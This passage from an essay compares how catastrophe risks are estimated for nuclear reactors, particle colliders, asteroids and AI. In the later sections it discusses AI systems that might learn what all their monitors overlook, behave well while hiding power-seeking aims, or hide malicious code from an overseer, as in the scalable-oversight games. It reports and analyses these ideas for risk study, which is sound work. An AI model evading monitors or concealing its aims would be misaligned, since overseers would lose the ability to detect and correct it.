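His other objection was that nobody can prove the list of sequences is complete. A sequence that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the total, so omitting it makes a plant look safer than it is. (Omitting a safeguard, such as the crew's ability to pump in water with a fire engine, makes the plant look more dangerous than it is.) In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the control cables, which disabled much of the emergency cooling. An analyst could have covered this accident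 without foreseeing the candle, but would still have had to think of a fire in the cables.

### The core-melt record

Rasmussen's study put the probability of a core melt at 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 20,000. Rasmussen thought this might be wrong by a factor of ten, so the true figure could be as high as one in 2,000. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC and chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not bound the uncertainty.

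The following year the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted, after light-water reactors had run for only about 700 reactor-years. The chance of a core melt that early was about 3 percent if the rate was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 30 percent if it was one in 2,000. So the accident counted against Rasmussen's central estimate without refuting his range. Weinberg wrote that one could rationalise most of the discrepancy in retrospect, because the reactor differed from those Rasmussen had studied. If so, the estimate had never properly applied to this reactor, and nobody had made much of that before the accident.

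By 1985 light-water reactors had run for another 1,500 reactor-years without a melt, and Weinberg used this record to test the estimates. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 1,500 clean years would be

(1 − 0.001)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

or 22 percent, so one could be 78 percent confident that the true rate was lower. This is the same reasoning that gives the 3/n bound for AI tests. Weinberg calculated that if 500 reactors ran until 2000 without another melt, one could be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than one in 3,000. For accident probabilities, he concluded, "time, so to speak, annihilates uncertainty".

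He had started counting just after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which made the record look better. Including that accident, there had been one core melt in about 2,200 reactor-years. Excluding it is fair only if the changes that followed made reactors significantly safer.

Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, a year after Weinberg's essay. The reactor was a Soviet design cooled by water but moderated by graphite, so strictly it did not count against the light-water record. That record stayed clean until 2011, when three light-water reactors melted down at Fukushima within a few days.

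Accident rates calculated from the same history still differ. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts three significant accidents at power plants in over 20,000 reactor-years. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of accidents, so Rose and Sweeting (2016) used lists compiled by the *Guardian* and by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, and found one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, many at early experimental reactors, or one per 1,900 reactor-years.

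| Source of the figure | Method | Reactor-years per core melt |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizing Energy | counted, research reactors included | 1,900 |
| Rose and Sweeting | counted | 3,704 |
| World Nuclear Association | counted, Fukushima as one accident | about 6,700 |
| Rasmussen's study | calculated | 20,000 |
| Light-water reactors generally | calculated | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| New reactor design in Finland | calculated | 500,000 |

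All three counts are worse than Rasmussen's central estimate, but two are within his factor of ten and the third is just outside it. His estimate was rather good, given that he had almost no accidents to work from. The lower figures calculated since then have no comparable support, although they may well be right for newer reactors.

Sornette and colleagues compared the calculated accident rates for existing and new reactors with the record of the first 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Even the highest rate in the usual range, one in 10,000 per reactor-year, implies roughly one accident with core damage over that period. There were three, counting Fukushima once. If that rate were correct, chance would produce three or more accidents between 8 and 19 percent of the time, so the record is only weak evidence against it.

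The comparison looks worse for large releases of radiation. Assessments put these at no more than one in 100,000 reactor-years, so the expected number was 0.1 or slightly more, and there were two. If the assessments were right, two or more would happen by chance at most about 1 percent of the time. But one of the two was at Chernobyl, which was not the type of light-water reactor the assessments covered. Without it there is one large release, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. Sornette and colleagues themselves warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

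One study examined 99 incidents of varying size at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009. Incidents with ten times the loss were only about a fifth as common, a much slower decline than the risk assessments had calculated. As a result, incidents costing over a billion dollars had happened roughly a hundred times as often as the assessments implied. After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by about 70 percent, but the proportion that became very expensive did not change noticeably. Operators seem to have become better at preventing incidents but not at keeping them from getting worse.

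*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which uses a larger set of incidents, also found that costly incidents became rarer after Chernobyl, while Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning. The two results can be reconciled because there have been too few core melts to show a trend unless it is very large. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) estimates a 50 percent chance that an event as costly as Fukushima occurs every 60 to 150 years.

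Rose and Sweeting warned in 2016 that more than one core melt could occur in the following decade. None has occurred in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since. At the rate they estimated, the chance of a decade without one was about 30 percent, so this record is only weak evidence against their estimate. Time does reduce the uncertainty, as Weinberg said, but very slowly, and the reactors change in the meantime.

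### Downer's objection and the engineers' reply

John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology at the University of Bristol, doubts that anyone can know these figures. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) write that people trust engineers partly because engineering visibly works, since phones connect and bridges stay up. People extend this trust to the claim that a reactor will run for a million years between catastrophic failures, but experience has not confirmed that claim and would need thousands of years to do so. Until then, the claim rests on tests and models, and somebody has to judge how closely they resemble the real plant.

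Regulators require that some catastrophic failures of airliners be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. No test programme could demonstrate that either, but people are right to trust airliners. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that we can know jetliners in a way that we cannot know reactors. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for many hours a day, manufacturers change their designs cautiously, and investigators have learned from decades of crashes. The record of the last model is therefore a good guide to the next. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and learning about them from decades of meltdowns would be unacceptable.

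Engineers can accept much of this. Sornette and colleagues write that specialists long ago stopped treating the result of an assessment as the true risk. They use it to find weak points and decide where money will do the most good. In the small event tree, for example, protecting the two generators from floods may well reduce the risk more than buying a third, and that conclusion holds even if every number in the tree is somewhat wrong. Rasmussen's study drew attention to small leaks and human error when regulators worried mostly about large pipes breaking, and Three Mile Island later began with a small leak that the operators misread. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which discusses Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk assessment, credits the method with protecting Toledo, Ohio.

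In this reply the engineers defend using the calculations to compare designs, but largely give up the absolute probability of an accident. Some decisions depend on that probability, however. Downer and Ramana point out that American regulators treat an accident on the scale of Fukushima as "hypothetical" because its calculated probability is so low. Evacuation zones and stocks of medicine are therefore designed for smaller leaks, and a nuclear plant could operate 35 miles north of Manhattan. If the number is only useful for comparing designs, it is a weak reason not to plan for such an accident.

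### Carlsmith's six premises

People who ask about the probability of an AI catastrophe also want an absolute number. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one, using a method very like following a single branch of an event tree. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He broke the route from such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave his credence in each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

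| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
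| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's figure includes permanent disempowerment that people survive, so it is not an estimate of extinction. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent but did not give new credences for the six premises.

Each credence is conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent. The main difference from the reactor calculation is that none of the credences is based on an observed frequency. Carlsmith gives reasons for every number, some of them good, but he has no equivalent of the data from starting thousands of generators.

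Small changes to the probabilities of the premises change their product a lot. Raising each by 10 percentage points (and the last to 100 percent) gives 12.7 percent, while lowering each by 10 points gives 1.6 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. Some premises affect the total more than others. Someone who is now certain of the first premise gets about 8 percent, and doubling the third from 40 to 80 percent doubles the total, but becoming certain of the last barely changes it.

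The same arithmetic may explain part of the thousandfold gap between Hinton and LeCun, because moderate disagreements about each step can multiply into a large disagreement about the result. A person who gives each of six premises a probability of 68 percent gets an overall probability of 10 percent, while one who gives each of them 22 percent gets about 0.01 percent. Neither Hinton nor LeCun calculated his figure this way, however, and they were talking about extinction.

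Carlsmith discusses several ways a chain like this can mislead. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may assign too little probability to the later ones. They also hesitate to give any premise a very high credence, so the final probability depends on how many premises there are. Someone who never goes above 90 percent on any premise can't get beyond 53 percent with six premises, or 28 percent with twelve. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises (65, 35 and 20 percent) and again got about 5 percent. This is weak confirmation because he knew the first answer and was trying to be consistent. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because a single premise may hide several things that all have to happen.

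A chain of premises is also incomplete in the way that bothered Weinberg. A reactor analyst adds up the probabilities of many accident sequences, whereas Carlsmith calculated the probability of only one. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which AI systems seize power without meeting all six premises, and he left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as people using AI to do the damage. If the credences are right, 5 percent is a lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe. But he also worried that his estimate might be too high, because the story struck him as "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

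### Adapting the method to AI systems

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is a more systematic attempt. It proposes a procedure for assessing a particular AI system, with a spreadsheet to guide the assessors. The assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and of the parts of society it could harm. For each entry, they write down scenarios and trace the steps between the system and the harm in both directions.

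In a simple case, the probability of a misuse scenario is the probability that the capability exists, times the probability that somebody misuses it if it exists, times the probability of harm if somebody does. Test results can inform individual steps in the scenario. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, for example, this is partial evidence of how likely a criminal is to get past it. Where there is little evidence, assessors choose a broad band instead of an exact probability. The highest band runs from even odds down to one in ten, and the lowest covers probabilities below one in a trillion.

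The bands avoid false precision, but multiplying uncertain numbers still compounds the uncertainty. If assessors know the probability of each of three steps only to within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. The procedure also converts each scenario's probability and severity into a risk level and reports the highest, whereas reactor analysts add their sequences up. Ten equally bad and equally likely scenarios would therefore get the same headline result as one, although a separate table shows how many there are.

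Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that some engineering methods do not carry over to AI. An analyst can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network that way. Developers also keep retraining the system or replacing it with a new version. Downer's point about airliners therefore applies with more force here, because a clean record for last year's model is a poor guide to this year's if the new one can do things the old one could not.

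AI also makes shared causes of failure harder to deal with. Suppose a developer runs three monitors and each misses one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. But a system that has learned what one monitor overlooks may have learned what they all overlook, and then the figure could be close to one in ten. Carlsmith notes that an AI system that seeks power would be trying to defeat the people who wanted to stop it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is not trying to spread.

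Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can properly validate estimates for unprecedented events, and that two teams may not reach the same result. They claim only that writing down the steps and assumptions is better than relying on unexamined intuition. That seems right, and it resembles the engineers' reply to Downer. This argument supports using the method to find the weakest safeguard, but not using it to announce the probability of catastrophe.

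### Experience that cannot accumulate, and near misses

Weinberg expected operating experience to eventually show how likely a reactor accident is. The world's reactors together add about 450 reactor-years of experience every year, because they run side by side and a meltdown at one doesn't prevent observation of the others. For a global catastrophe, there is only one world to observe, so each year adds only one year of experience. Three years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a yearly probability above 63 percent. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such years, during which AI would have to stay much the same. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody could record it.

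Near misses can partly substitute for data on accidents. Suppose that in 10,000 reactor-years there were 20 occasions when only one safeguard prevented a melt, and that this safeguard fails one time in 50. We would then expect 0.4 melts, or one in 25,000 reactor-years, even if no core had ever melted. The NRC has analysed such precursors since 1979, as the Lewis group recommended, and Sornette and colleagues also want assessors to make more use of them.

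A near miss can also expose a sequence of failures that nobody had taken seriously. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed in time, and the reactor was running at low power. Eighteen months later, nearly the same sequence melted the core at Three Mile Island, where no one had warned the operators about the earlier event.

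AI developers can collect near misses too, such as a system that evades a safeguard and does limited damage before somebody stops it. Carlsmith expects a good number of these before any failure on the scale of a trillion dollars, which is one reason he did not assign a higher probability to his fourth premise. Near misses would provide evidence about the early steps of his argument, but much less about whether people could recover from a trillion-dollar failure, because nobody has a record of how often people recover from failures that large.

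The number of near misses may also be misleading. Carlsmith points out that an AI system with long-term aims might behave well for a long time after deployment because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk of discovery. A long period without near misses is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a system than for a valve, which cannot hide its wear from an inspector.

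## Catastrophe questions that physics could answer

Some catastrophes that have never happened are easier to assess than a reactor accident. Physicists have not needed event trees or near misses to work out whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, or how often large asteroids hit it.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nuclei in it. The energy released could heat the neighbouring air until that fused too, and the reaction could spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. The fullest surviving answer is a report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski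 and Cloyd Marvin in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

Their argument compares how fast burning air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as its electrons radiate light, which escapes because air is transparent. If the losses are larger than the gains at every temperature, the fire goes out no matter what started it. They most feared a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei. Nobody had measured how readily these fuse, so the three physicists assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch, which exaggerates the danger.

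Even then the losses were larger. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter and fell to around two at over 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air nearly 60 metres in radius to that temperature, because the products of fusion would escape from a smaller one. They calculated that this would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, whereas the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In so large a volume, the electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through. This loss "will make a chain reaction in air impossible", according to a sentence quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

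The report ends less confidently. It allows for a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument is complex and has little experimental basis. Later physicists did that work, and by 1979 the theory was good enough to show how different the world would have to be for ignition to be possible. That year Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory, calculated that the oceans could burn if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and somebody set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

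In a well-known 1959 account of this risk, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have called off the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive such a figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too high. Kent still thinks Compton gave the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck. The physicists had a good argument that ignition was impossible, and if Kent is right, the three in a million was Compton's personal estimate.

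### Collisions that have already happened

Colliders are a harder case because physicists build them to reach conditions in which their theories are untested. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State in 2000, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, critics feared that the collisions might create a small black hole or a strangelet that would consume the Earth, and some of them went to court. A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the nuclei it touched into more of itself.

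But similar collisions happen naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that over 3 × 10²² sufficiently energetic cosmic rays have struck the Earth, while the LHC's two main detectors would record about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in their lifetime. The Earth has therefore been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. By the 3/n rule used for AI tests, the Earth's survival alone would only limit the risk to about 3 in 100,000. That survival is also doubtful evidence, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Ellis and colleagues get 10³¹ programmes by including the stars in the visible universe.

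However, whatever a cosmic ray creates flies on at high speed, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave their product almost at rest. An uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC might stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes and have nevertheless survived.

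Strangelets need a different argument, because fast ones would probably break up on impact. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough to end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so Dar and his colleagues put the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth in ten years at no more than one in 50 million (2 × 10⁻⁸).

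They called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues also wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63 percent. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues originally wrote in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that even a bound as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed the phrase after Kent objected.

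Kent was asking whether the bound was enough on its own to justify the experiment. Answering that means supposing that the true risk is as high as the bound allows, and Kent seems right that 120 expected deaths is too many. De Rújula called the multiplication behind that figure "absurd". It would be absurd as a prediction, since an upper bound is compatible with no risk at all, as Kent himself says. Kent argued, by comparison with British rules on nuclear waste, that the risk of destroying the Earth should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

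Jaffe and colleagues replied that they had never relied mainly on the bounds. For strangelets to be dangerous, four separate things would have to be true, and theory made each unlikely. The bounds also depend on theory, which is needed to decide which natural collisions are similar enough to count. RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are rare in cosmic rays. Kent found in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the Moon's survival gives no bound if only collisions involving gold count.

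### From small impacts to large ones

Nobody has recorded the impact of an asteroid a kilometre across, but small ones arrive all the time. Instruments detect the fireballs they make in the atmosphere and the flashes when tiny ones hit the Moon. The rate of impacts falls with size roughly as a power law:

rate of impacts by bodies wider than D ∝ D⁻ᵇ

On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which one can extend to sizes nobody has seen arrive. The result depends heavily on the slope. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) compares a slope of 2.70, from fireballs, with one of 2.28, from lunar flashes. Suppose a body wider than 10 metres arrives every ten years. A kilometre is 100 times 10 metres, so with the steeper slope bodies wider than a kilometre are 100^2.70, or about 250,000, times rarer and arrive every 2.5 million years. With the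 shallower slope they arrive every 360,000 years.

This is the same kind of extrapolation as the straight line for radiation, but astronomers can check it by counting asteroids. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimate that about 830 asteroids wider than a kilometre come near the Earth. Orbital calculations give each a chance of nearly two in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year. Multiplying the two gives one impact in about 640,000 years, which lies between the two extrapolations. The methods agree less well for small bodies. At 10 metres, the asteroid count implies an impact every 40 years, while fireballs imply one every ten years, and Nesvorný and colleagues do not know why the rates differ.

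*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) collects estimates, going back to 1941, of the chance that an asteroid wider than 140 metres will hit the Earth. An estimate from 1958 put the yearly chance at 4.6 in 100,000, and two recent ones put it at 4 in 100,000. The paper's own estimate is 9 in 100,000, from a simulation in which only three of five million asteroids hit the Earth in 150 years. Astronomers discovered thousands of asteroids in the more than sixty years these estimates span, and the agreement between the estimates suggests that astronomers have not missed a whole class of asteroids. They can also track an asteroid once they have found it, and none of the known ones has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth.

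Physics has given a good estimate of how often large asteroids hit Earth, but the effects of an impact are less certain. Dust might block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis. Researchers have little data to test their models of this, so estimates of how many people would die are less reliable.

Physicists could answer these questions because they had a tested theory that covers the case, a natural experiment that has already run many times, or both. Theory was almost enough for the atmosphere question, since the physics of radiation and electric repulsion holds for any bomb. A natural experiment made the collider question manageable. The asteroid estimates use both.

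### When the argument itself may be wrong

Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who wrote the LHC review, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

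P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that this is 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁷ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶

The total risk is eleven times the calculated risk, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more precise calculation would hardly help, because the total would still be one in a million even if the calculated risk were 10⁻⁴⁰.

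An estimate of one in a thousand for the chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The supernova argument for RHIC has about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in part of its safety case, which had treated the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. Their corrected argument still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

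The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it. In the example, a value of one in 100 makes the total about 10⁻⁵, while one in a million leaves it almost at 10⁻⁷. Jaffe and colleagues would choose a very low value, because they argue that the assumptions that defeat their bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. That is reasonable, but the value would be a credence rather than something they calculated.

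Additional arguments help if an error in one would not undermine the others. The case against dangerous black holes rests on several arguments. Theory predicts that they would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If they lost their charge, dense stars should have stopped them. But a mistake about gravity at very small distances could weaken more than one of these arguments.

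The formula makes little difference to large probabilities. If an argument implies a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed barely matters. The formula matters more for small probabilities, such as LeCun's 0.01 percent. If that figure came from an argument with a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the risk were 1 percent in that case, the total would be about 0.11 percent. A credence should already allow for such doubts, so this is an objection to LeCun only if he has left them out.

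### The Compton constant

AI has neither support so far. No natural process has produced billions of systems more capable than people, with results that astronomers can observe. Failures of current AI systems, like small impacts, are frequent enough to study. But gravity acts the same way on a 10-metre rock and a 10-kilometre one, whereas a very capable AI system may fail in ways that a weaker one can't, for instance by deceiving the people who check it. Nobody has a counterpart to the energy balance either, a quantity that would settle the question regardless of the system's design.

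Tegmark nevertheless thinks developers should calculate the risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the one Kent quotes. An archived *Guardian* report on the proposal (News Sniffer, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it*) gives Compton's figure as one in three million.

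The researchers began by measuring how well weaker language models can supervise stronger ones. They set models against each other in four games, such as one in which a model hides malicious code in a program and another tries to find it. They then fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, taken from a public ranking. Finally, they calculated the chance that oversight succeeds when a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied the chances of success at each step, as in an event tree.

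When the stronger model was far enough ahead that it would win ten out of eleven ordinary comparisons, the best such chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other three games it succeeded between 9.4 and 13.5 percent of the time. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark has put the chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90 percent, which is close to the failure rates in those three games.

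The measurements are useful for comparing ways of supervising a model, but it is much harder to derive a probability of losing control from them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the models were role-playing deception on instruction, and that the steps of real oversight may not be independent. The larger difficulty is that there is no theory for determining which game, if any, real oversight resembles. The chance of failure is 48 percent if it resembles the debate and about 90 percent if it resembles the others, and it could be far from either figure. Konopinski and his colleagues also lacked a measurement, but they knew how the missing quantity entered their calculation and could use its worst possible value. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar contrast between AI and asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

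*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of objection that risk managers often have to get rough probabilities from experts' judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the choices. This is a fair defence of using a rough number, but a Compton constant published by developers today would still be a credence, and calling it a constant would make it look more like a measurement than it is.

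## Which parts of the AI question can be tested

Nobody has an equivalent of an energy balance for AI, so no single calculation will settle whether it could cause a catastrophe. Researchers can still test parts of the question, and Weinberg's two questions about a reactor's safety rods suggest how to identify those parts. Engineers can work out what would happen if every rod failed as the turbine shut down, because they take the failure as given. But they would have to know every possible cause of failure to say whether all the rods can ever fail together.

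Suppose an AI system is able to disable a country's power grid, that it tries to, and that nobody can stop it. Hardly anyone doubts that many people would die. People disagree about whether all of this could come true together, and no single kind of evidence would settle that. It helps to ask five separate questions:

- What can AI systems do?
- How do they behave in tests?
- Does that behaviour carry over to high-stakes use and to stronger systems?
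- Could people stop a system that went wrong?
- What will companies and states choose to do?

Weinberg counted a question as trans-scientific if scientists could not answer it from what they already knew or from research they could do "reasonably rapidly and without disproportionate expense". A question can therefore become scientific simply because the research gets cheaper.

### What systems can do

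Researchers can test whether an AI system can do a task by having it try. It is harder to find a scale for comparing systems of very different ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the time people take to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals, who spent 2,529 hours attempting the tasks, and estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. Each model attempted each task about eight times.

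Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are therefore a measure of task difficulty, based on how long a skilled person would take, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

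GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten months after o3. If both figures are right, the horizon doubled in less than four months, on average, between those two releases.

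Succeeding half the time is a low standard for many purposes. The tasks at which models succeeded 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than those at which they succeeded half the time. If they were five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the curve implies 99 percent success only on tasks about 200 times shorter than the horizon, or about half a minute for o3. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure reliability that high, so this is only an extrapolation from the curve. The reliability a dangerous system would need depends on the danger. It would need a lot to get a hundred steps right in a row, but very little if it could keep trying until something worked.

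Later analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the scale is uneven. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

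By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's existing tasks to measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on much longer tasks and on some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They did worse when METR had them design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI, a research group, also found that the recent acceleration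 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically marked answers.

The ability to do AI research matters more than most for catastrophe, because it could speed up the development of all the others. If AI systems have it, stronger systems may arrive sooner than anyone has prepared for. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI had already sped up research at the company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted from the published report.

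*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of it. Unlike the 1.9, which comes from data, the 80 percent is a judgement, so even a question about what systems can do has a part that nobody has measured. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

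An experiment is the better way to establish a cause. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot used only one task and had no group working without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is becoming difficult. METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that its trial of how much AI speeds up software developers had become unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part.

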